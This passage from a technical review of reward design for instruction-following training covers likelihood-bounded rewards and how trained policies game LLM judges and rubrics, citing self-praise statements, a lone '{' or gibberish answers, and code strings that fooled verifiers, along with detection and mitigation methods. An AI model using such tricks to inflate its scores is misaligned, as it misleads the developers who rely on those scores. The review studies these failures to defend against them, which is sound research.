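CALIF kept answer quality at its starting level, but constraint satisfaction rose by only 7.66 points, compared with 17.95 for checker-only training. Some of that difference was probably literal compliance that users wouldn't miss, but the averages don't show how much.

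With CALIF, quality rose by 0.01 points on prompts that the model passed both before and after training. In the example about preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, the checker-trained model had listed only the four terms. The CALIF model put a definition after each separator, passed the check and scored 6 for quality. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the two methods' responses directly, in both orders. CALIF won 78.1% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

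On the three rubric benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while checker-only training did so in 14. Three of CALIF's five failures were on ComplexBench's utility metric, where scores changed by −0.92 to +0.60 points. CALIF therefore improved instruction-following in general but left the usefulness of answers about the same.

The paper doesn't compare CALIF with a checker-only run that stops early. That comparison would be useful because, for Tülu 3, early stopping protected ordinary answers at least as well as a reward-model bonus did.

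### Likelihood inflation and the need for both bounds

A simpler design would drop the bounds and reward higher likelihood directly. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B without a reasoning trace, with the reward

*V* + 0.1 × e^ℓ

for any response that satisfied at least one constraint. They also removed each of CALIF's bounds in turn.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens |
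|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker plus direct likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The direct reward more than tripled the length of responses and made them even worse than checker-only training did. Much of the added text was repetition, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Yoon and colleagues call this likelihood inflation. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next repetition almost with certainty, so each repetition raises the average likelihood.

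He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same problem when they trained a model on mathematics with its own confidence as the only reward. Averaging over tokens led to repetitive padding. Multiplying the token probabilities led to overly brief answers, as would be expected, since the product shrinks as an answer gets longer.

The problem predates reinforcement learning on likelihoods. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 people to rate text by GPT-2, an early language model. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, because the most likely text was often extremely repetitive. Zhang and colleagues proposed discarding text above a likelihood cut-off, much as CALIF gives no reward above its upper bound.

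*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model's reasoning according to how probable it makes a given reference answer. Because the scored text is fixed, the model can't pad it. The log-probability of the reference answer was the only likelihood reward in the paper that worked well on both short and long answers. But this design needs a reference answer for each prompt, and if the prompt has constraints, the reference answer would have to meet them.

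CALIF's two bounds prevent different failures. Without the lower bound, the nine-word sentence would earn the same 1.1 as the 150-word recipe, and training without it had almost the same effect as training with the checker alone. Without the upper bound, the repeated phrase would also earn 1.1, and responses grew longer and worse when it was removed in training, though much less than with the direct reward.

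### Why a stronger KL penalty doesn't do the same

The KL penalty already favours text that the reference policy considers likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that training with the penalty is equivalent to training on the adjusted reward

*r* + β(log π_ref(*y*) − log π(*y*))

where *r* is the original reward and π is the policy being trained. The first logarithm rewards likely text. The second discourages the policy from concentrating on a few responses, which counteracts the collapse into predictable text. The direct likelihood reward has no term of its own to do this, and the KL penalty in those runs was weak.

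In IF-RLVR, however, the penalty uses the likelihood of a response given the whole prompt, including the constraint. If the reference policy usually ignores a constraint, the penalty pulls the trained policy back towards responses that break it. CALIF uses the likelihood given the request alone, and it gives no reward to a response that fails every check. It also treats all likelihoods between the bounds equally.

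The results fit this explanation. With the KL penalty that restored the original quality (β = 0.05), constraint satisfaction on Qwen3-1.7B rose by only 0.78 points. CALIF raised it by 6.56 points at about the same quality. At every bonus size from 0.001 to 1, CALIF improved constraint satisfaction without lowering quality, since even the smallest bonus can work in groups that are otherwise tied.

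CALIF also largely preserved quality without a KL penalty. In that setup, it needs no more passes of the reference policy than ordinary IF-RLVR with a penalty.

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off for mathematical ability in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*. They trained a model on mathematics and then on constraints, with β set to 0, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12 in the second stage. The largest value mostly preserved the mathematics score but gave the smallest gains in constraint-following. No value both preserved the mathematics score and matched the constraint-following gains from training without a penalty.

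### A matched test against judges

Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a version of Pyatkin and colleagues' threshold bonus. A response that satisfied at least one constraint earned *V* + 0.1 if a judge's score was above that judge's average on the training prompts, and *V* otherwise. This version had no penalty for poor answers. The judge was either the starting model or the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B.

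| Model and source of bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | ComplexBench utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 58.60 |
| Tülu 3 8B, judged by itself | 28.11 | 4.64 | 57.69 |
| Tülu 3 8B, judged by the 30B model | 26.89 | 5.43 | 55.73 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 | 63.16 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, judged by itself | 39.33 | 5.23 | 61.90 |
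| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, judged by the 30B model | 41.00 | 5.32 | 62.94 |

CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 metrics for the Tülu model and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B. But the 30B judge led to higher response quality than CALIF for both models, and so did Qwen3-4B when it judged itself. Based on these results, a developer who cares more about response quality than about following constraints might prefer a judge.

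That advantage may come partly from how quality was measured. During training, the judges used the same instructions that GPT-5.6 Sol later used to rate quality, so training optimised the policy for that particular test. On ComplexBench utility, which uses different questions, CALIF scored highest in both settings, though for Qwen3-4B it beat the 30B judge by only 0.22 points.

The comparison also changes how cut-offs are set along with the quality signal. CALIF sets separate bounds for each prompt, while each judge has one cut-off for all prompts. A judge with per-prompt cut-offs might do better, so the results don't show that likelihood is a better signal of quality than a judge's score.

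### When likelihood is a poor guide to quality

The upper bound can exclude good answers from the reward. Suppose a constraint is so easy that it doesn't change how likely the model's responses are. The two bounds and the score of a new response from the starting policy are then three draws from the same distribution, so all six orders are equally likely. In only one of them is the new score above the lower bound and below the upper bound, so the response has a one-in-six chance of a bonus. It has a one-in-two chance of exceeding ℓ₁ and earning nothing, even if it is excellent and meets every constraint. By comparison, the cut-off that Zhang and colleagues used excluded less than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples.

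Meister and colleagues give another reason to doubt such a strict limit. They propose that good text has a log-probability close to the average for the model's own samples, whether above or below it. In their tests on stories and summaries, people rated text within one standard deviation of that average higher than text outside that range. CALIF's upper bound is a single-sample estimate of the same average, so some good text will lie above it.

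Yoon and colleagues tested less noisy bounds by drawing eight samples of each kind and computing a 95% confidence interval for each average. The wider of two versions raised constraint satisfaction from 28.78 to 30.67 and left quality at 4.00. The narrower version gave 28.67 for constraint satisfaction and 4.04 for quality. The exact position of the bounds therefore mattered little for Qwen3-1.7B.

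A harder problem arises when a constraint makes every good response improbable. IFBench includes constraints that require every *n*th word to be in French or forbid all spaces, and one of the training constraints puts every word in square brackets. Without that instruction in the prompt, even the best bracketed recipe would be very unlikely. If the reference policy's sample for the lower bound had no brackets, the bound would be far too high for any compliant recipe to reach. The recipe would then earn 1, the same as the single word "[Tiramisu]", so the reward would not discourage literal compliance.

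If the reference policy did use the brackets, the lower bound would be low enough to admit a good recipe, but the range between the bounds would be so wide that many poor responses could also earn the bonus. This weakness didn't cause a general decline in quality, since CALIF kept average quality near or above its starting level on every category of IFBench constraint, including those on individual words.

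Constraints that require copying could cause the opposite problem. Some training prompts tell the model to repeat the request instead of answering it. After the first few words, a copy is easy to predict, so its average likelihood may exceed that of a natural answer. A correct response would then get no reward.

A likelihood between the bounds also doesn't guarantee a good answer, because a response could combine repetitive text with improbable text and still have an ordinary average. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that a policy quickly learned to exploit confidence scores from a frozen model, while scores from the current policy stayed reliable. CALIF also uses a frozen model, but its upper bound blocks the simplest form of exploitation. Its responses were almost as varied as the starting model's, with 69.8% of two-token sequences distinct.

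The reference policy also limits how much answers can improve. CALIF assumes the reference policy already answers requests well, and its bonus is the same for a typical answer as for an excellent one. If the reference policy's usual tiramisu recipe leaves out the chilling time, a new recipe that also omits it can earn the full reward, whereas a capable judge could give a higher reward to a recipe that includes it.

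This may matter less for larger models, whose ordinary answers are better. Yoon and colleagues found literal compliance in frontier models but tested CALIF only on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

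## How policies game reward models and judges, and what limits it

Besides repeating phrases to inflate their likelihood, policies can raise their quality scores without writing better answers by exploiting judges and reward models. The example closest to constraint-following comes from *AdvancedIF* (Meta, November 2025), which describes training the language model Llama 4 Maverick with a reward of 1 if a judge marked every item of the prompt's rubric as met, and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The judge read these statements as part of the response and was misled into giving unearned rewards, an error that a program counting words can't make.

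As a first remedy, the developers fine-tuned the judge on experts' item-by-item verdicts for about 5,000 prompts, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding it for the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its agreement with experts, measured by F1 score (0 to 1), rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. As a second remedy, they added two items to every rubric, one checking that the response is free of oddities such as long self-evaluations and one checking that it is complete, with no cut-off last sentence.

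*AdvancedIF* reports that the added items "fully address" the problem. This claim is based on reading sample responses. The paper prints one comparison for each remedy and gives no count of how often the behaviour occurred. In the comparison for the added items, a teacher asks for five number jokes. With the items, the policy just writes the jokes. Without them, it follows each joke with a note that it meets the requirements, then revises and reprints the whole set.

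The prompt used to compare the fine-tuned judge with the original asks for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original judge counted its own exclamation marks and rewrote the invitation repeatedly. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge wrote one clean invitation, but with ten exclamation marks. Fine-tuning the judge stopped the visible gaming in this example, but a program would still have been better at counting.

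In the developers' comparison of reward rules, the model scored 51.4 before training, 58.1 after training with the all-or-nothing reward, and 53.6 with the fraction of items met. The developers report an average of 55.7 for an equal mix of the two, but the mix's three category scores average only 52.8, so at least one of the published figures is wrong and the mix may have done worst. The comparison doesn't measure self-praise, so it can't show which reward is hardest to game.

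### When the reward rises and quality falls

Researchers studied this problem in reward models before rubrics became common. The standard result, which *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites, comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They trained policies on one reward model and used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. The training score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. This is called reward-model over-optimization.

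Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found the same pattern with LLM judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric items that a judge marked as met. The training judge was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the reward.

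Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the items that the training judge had newly marked as met. They define the exploitation rate as the share of these items, weighted by importance, that all three frontier models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the three models before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
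| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of what GPT-4o-mini newly rewarded late in training was wrong, even though its 82.9% agreement on medical responses looks reasonable. That figure comes from the untrained model's responses, and training then moved the policy towards responses that the judge misgraded. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

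The three models aren't perfect graders either, though they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, support their grades. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

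- **Partial matches (36.0%)**: the judge gave credit for part of an item. For a tiramisu rubric, this could mean accepting a chilling time when the item also asked for the reason.
- **Unstated content (34.6%)**: the judge inferred something that the response never said.
- **Loose matches (29.4%)**: the judge accepted a related point in place of the required one.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

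### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

Better grading didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the starting policy with the medical policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts. The models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but chose the starting policy on 78.4% when they weren't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

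A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains" items that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other items they met fell slightly. Responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational and comes from only one training run per setting, so it doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

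A maximum word count would discourage this kind of padding because every extra sentence brings the response closer to failing the check, while a minimum word count would encourage it.

### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In June 2026, a group led by Tsinghua University avoided this by planting one known bias in each run. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the reward

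clean judge's score + 0.5 × *b*

where *b* is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of prompts. One was HealthBench, and the other was VerInstruct, the instruction-following data from the VerIF experiments.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, all except blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. The table shows the VerInstruct runs. "Onset" is the estimated step by which the two scores had clearly diverged and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

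| Training judge | Onset | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No planted bias | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bias for certain words | step 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bias for a fixed format | step 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bias for self-praise | step 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Every planted bias left the model worse at following constraints than before training. Self-praise lowered the IFBench score most, by 8 points, yet that model scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the starting model. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the biases that the policy learned to exploit. A good score from an LLM judge after training therefore doesn't rule out that the policy gamed the judge used during training.

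The policy found a bias sooner if the planted feature already tended to appear in good responses. During the first 60 steps, successful VerInstruct responses contained certain words slightly more often than unsuccessful ones, and self-praise less often. Ordinary training therefore made the words more frequent before the policy had learned that they earned a bonus. The format bias spread slowly even after onset, probably because the format was harder to write. Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

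### Detecting gaming during training

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs to find when gaming began. It receives each prompt, rubric, response and total score, but not the two judges' separate scores. The agent compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrows down when the policy started using it.

The best version detected gaming in all six affected runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six, but its average error ranged from 33 to 70 steps depending on the model it used. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. All six runs contained gaming with a single planted bias, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms or how well it handles several biases at once.

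Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses per prompt with the rubric included in the prompt. The method compares the average log-likelihood of these responses with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write responses that meet the rubric without seeing it.

In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, although the reward kept rising. In all four main runs, the gap reached its best point within 100 steps of the best score from the three frontier models, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the gap tracks how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it may not reveal problems the rubric leaves out.

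### Why an accurate judge can still fail in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that testing a judge on a fixed set of responses, the normal way to choose one, can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with reference answers. A program first compared each answer with the reference, and a language model then reviewed the answers the program rejected. This is the reverse of a gate, because the reviewing model could overturn a failed check.

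With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the reviewer, the policy averaged 57.3 on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 with the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the reviewer. On a fixed test, the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its approvals that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned reviewer reached a best score of only 55.6. After about 450 steps, its reward rose sharply while its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to submit a single "{" or a long string of gibberish as its answer.

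The researchers then tried 13 such tricks on a range of reviewers. Fine-tuning had made their own reviewer easier to fool. For example, the fine-tuned reviewer accepted wrong answers that began with a false claim of authority 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. Almost none of the tricks worked on xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. When it was the reviewer in training, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout. It was also more accurate on the fixed test than the fine-tuned reviewer. A reviewer can therefore be both accurate and hard to fool, but its score on the fixed test doesn't show whether it is hard to fool.

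*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with agents that use simulated phone apps. Its verifier requires exact matches for details such as contact IDs and uses an LLM judge for free text such as messages. The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded runs, compared with 72% for a judge alone. But an agent trained with an early version learned to fill text fields with code strings that overwhelmed the judge. The developers fixed this by adding a check on writing style. The 98% figure may describe the repaired version, but even then it is weak evidence that the verifier resists gaming, because recorded runs contain few attempts to fool it.

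The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a task in which a program can compute the true quality of every response. A model had to name the features of a request that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. One flawed scorer checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones.

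After training on this scorer, the policy cited about eight features when three were enough. Its reward reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The flawed scorer also caused harm in replications, though the amount varied. A scorer that used an LLM judge to identify the cited features did no harm, because it still ranked responses in nearly the right order.

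Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a scorer before training to measure how often it ranks the worse of two responses higher, using pairs that include likely tricks. The flawed scorer made this error 20.8% of the time. To test a recipe judge, a developer could pair a good recipe with a padded version, and a bare list with one that includes self-praise.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

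Such tests can reveal more flaws than a policy will ever use. The untrained DeepSeek reviewer failed many of them, yet the policy in Huang and colleagues' runs didn't exploit it. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed an explanation. Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge accepts it. They therefore define a trick's exposure as the expected number of times per training step that it earns a reward:

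exposure = responses per step × share of responses using the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

Suppose a step has 256 responses. A trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, the expected number of responses per step that fool the judge. A trick that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The policy should therefore exploit the first trick sooner, even though the second fools the judge more often when it appears.

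The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using 14 tricks and seven judges. The policy began exploiting a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. That trick had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. In six further runs with only two tricks, exposure also correctly predicted which trick the policy would exploit first and roughly when.

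All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Few honest answers to these problems earned a reward, so GRPO gave each successful exploit an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. An empty response similarly gets a large advantage when it is the only one to satisfy a difficult constraint.

The researchers reran four of the main runs with a rule blocking one trick, and in every run the policy still exploited the judge with another. Where the rule blocked the trick that had won out in the original run, exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

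The method also has limits. The untrained policy used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too rarely for exploitation to begin within 300 steps, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to the fine-tuning data. Examples containing the tricks made up about a quarter of that data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the two-trick runs. The method covers only tricks that the developer has thought of.

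### Changing the rubric during training

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, removes a random share of the rubric items from the reward at every training step, which makes each item a less dependable target. It scores all the responses in a group on the same remaining items, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

Randomly removing items makes it riskier to rely on just one. Suppose one response leads its group by 3 points because of a single item, and another leads by 3 points because of three items worth 1 point each. If each item has a 50% chance of being removed, both leads average 1.5 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the second only 0.87. A response that is better in several ways therefore gets a steadier reward than one that exploits a single item. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

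The experiments used Qwen3 models trained on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the gold judge and scored the models on separate test questions. The table shows the results for the 8B model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600. Overclaims are items that the training judge accepted but the gold judge rejected.

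| Items removed | Medicine: peak gold | Late gold | Late overclaims | Science: peak gold | Late gold | Late overclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout raised the late gold score by up to 7 points in science and 2 in medicine, but it didn't stop the decline. On the science questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the items removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

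Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so a developer who could detect the peak would gain more by stopping there than by relying on dropout. On the science questions, ordinary training peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late score with dropout. Finding the peak requires regular checks by a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge in these experiments. Dropout needs no extra judging and gives some protection if training runs too long.

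Random removal works less well when several items reward the same thing. If two items both require clear headings, removing each with 50% probability drops the requirement only 25% of the time. Removing similar items together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the gold score further at every model size tested.

In a reward that also includes constraint checkers, it would make sense to apply dropout only to the judge's items. Dropping the word-limit check in some steps would reward overlong answers in those steps, and a word counter has no misjudgments for the policy to exploit.

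### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric before the policy can find them. Their October method, RubricArmor, has a language model repeat the following steps for up to seven rounds:

1. Write a response that meets every rubric item but has a serious defect.
2. Ask a separate judge to confirm the defect.
3. Revise the rubric so that the response no longer gets full marks.
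4. Check that the revision targets the defect and keeps the other valid items.

For example, "names the ingredients and the method" would accept "Layer coffee-soaked biscuits with mascarpone." A repaired rubric might also ask for quantities.

The repaired rubrics correctly identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average across nine tests, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of rubric items barely changed, so the improvement came from better items. Asking the model to describe possible defects without writing a full response raised accuracy only to 71.7%.

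The researchers then trained three small models with GRPO on each kind of rubric. These are their length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.6 | 28.9 | 40.0 |
| Written in one attempt | 18.2 | 30.2 | 41.7 |
| Repaired with RubricArmor | 24.3 | 33.6 | 42.4 |

RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks, but this is only indirect evidence that it reduces gaming. The researchers point to its lead on scores corrected for length and formatting, but they didn't track a gold score during training or count exploited items. Better rubrics could also have improved the results by rewarding more of what makes an answer good, without reducing gaming.

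### Whether a gate protects against a gamed judge

Most of this evidence comes from medical, science or mathematics tasks. The main exceptions are *AdvancedIF* and the VerInstruct runs, which both used judges but no constraint-checking programs. None of these studies compares training the same policy with and without a gate when the policy games the judge, so what follows is reasoning from the reward formulas.

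A gate prevents an inflated judge score from offsetting a failed check. Suppose adding self-praise to the 230-word history of tiramisu raises its judge rating from 2 to 10. Under a weighted sum with a checker weight of 0.3, its advantage in the original four-response group rises from −1.52 to +0.20, so training reinforces it. The bare list, which meets the word limit, drops to −1.30. Under a gate, the history's reward is still 0. In this example, a checker weight of 0.5 would also keep its reward below those of the passing responses.

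This protection requires a gate that opens only when the response meets every constraint. If meeting one of five constraints is enough, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' formula, a gamed score can still make up for failing some of the others.

A gate also limits how much a passing response can gain from gaming, but it doesn't keep the passing responses in the right order. If the bare list adds self-praise and its rating rises from 3 to 10, its advantage under the gate with a sigmoid bonus rises from +0.73 to +1.09, while the proper recipe's advantage falls from +1.24 to +0.91. Both still rank far above the failing responses, but training now favours the list over the recipe.

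The limit disappears when every response passes, because GRPO then applies the quality differences at full strength. Suppose four passing responses are rated 10, 8, 7 and 7, and the one rated 10 is a bare list with self-praise added. Its advantage is +1.61, while the best real recipe gets +0.06. Groups in which every response passes are most common late in training, when gold scores were also falling in the studies above.

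The logical AND depends more on the judge than the gate does, because a bare list that fools the judge earns as much as a perfect recipe. Results from Lyu and colleagues suggest that exploitation starts with rare successes like this, which GRPO reinforces heavily when the rest of the group earns nothing. Under the gate, fooling the judge adds less reward because the list already earns some for passing the constraint checks.

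Their exposure formula can also include the checker. Under a gate, a trick earns the quality reward only if the response uses it, passes the check and fools the judge, so exposure is also multiplied by the chance that a response with the trick passes. Suppose that under a hard constraint, full answers pass 30% of the time and nearly empty ones 90%. The gate then blocks 70% of the full answers that use a trick, but only 10% of the nearly empty ones. This reduces gaming overall, but much of what remains would come from nearly empty responses.

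The agent in *Gaia2* is the closest real case. Its verifier required both exact matches and the judge's approval, and the agent still gamed the text fields that only the judge assessed. This fits the reasoning above, but there was no comparison run without the exact checks. The planted biases from Wang, Hao and colleagues would allow a direct test. A developer could add the self-praise bonus to a judge, train one policy with a gate and another with a weighted sum, and compare how often self-praise appears in responses that pass the check and in those that fail it.
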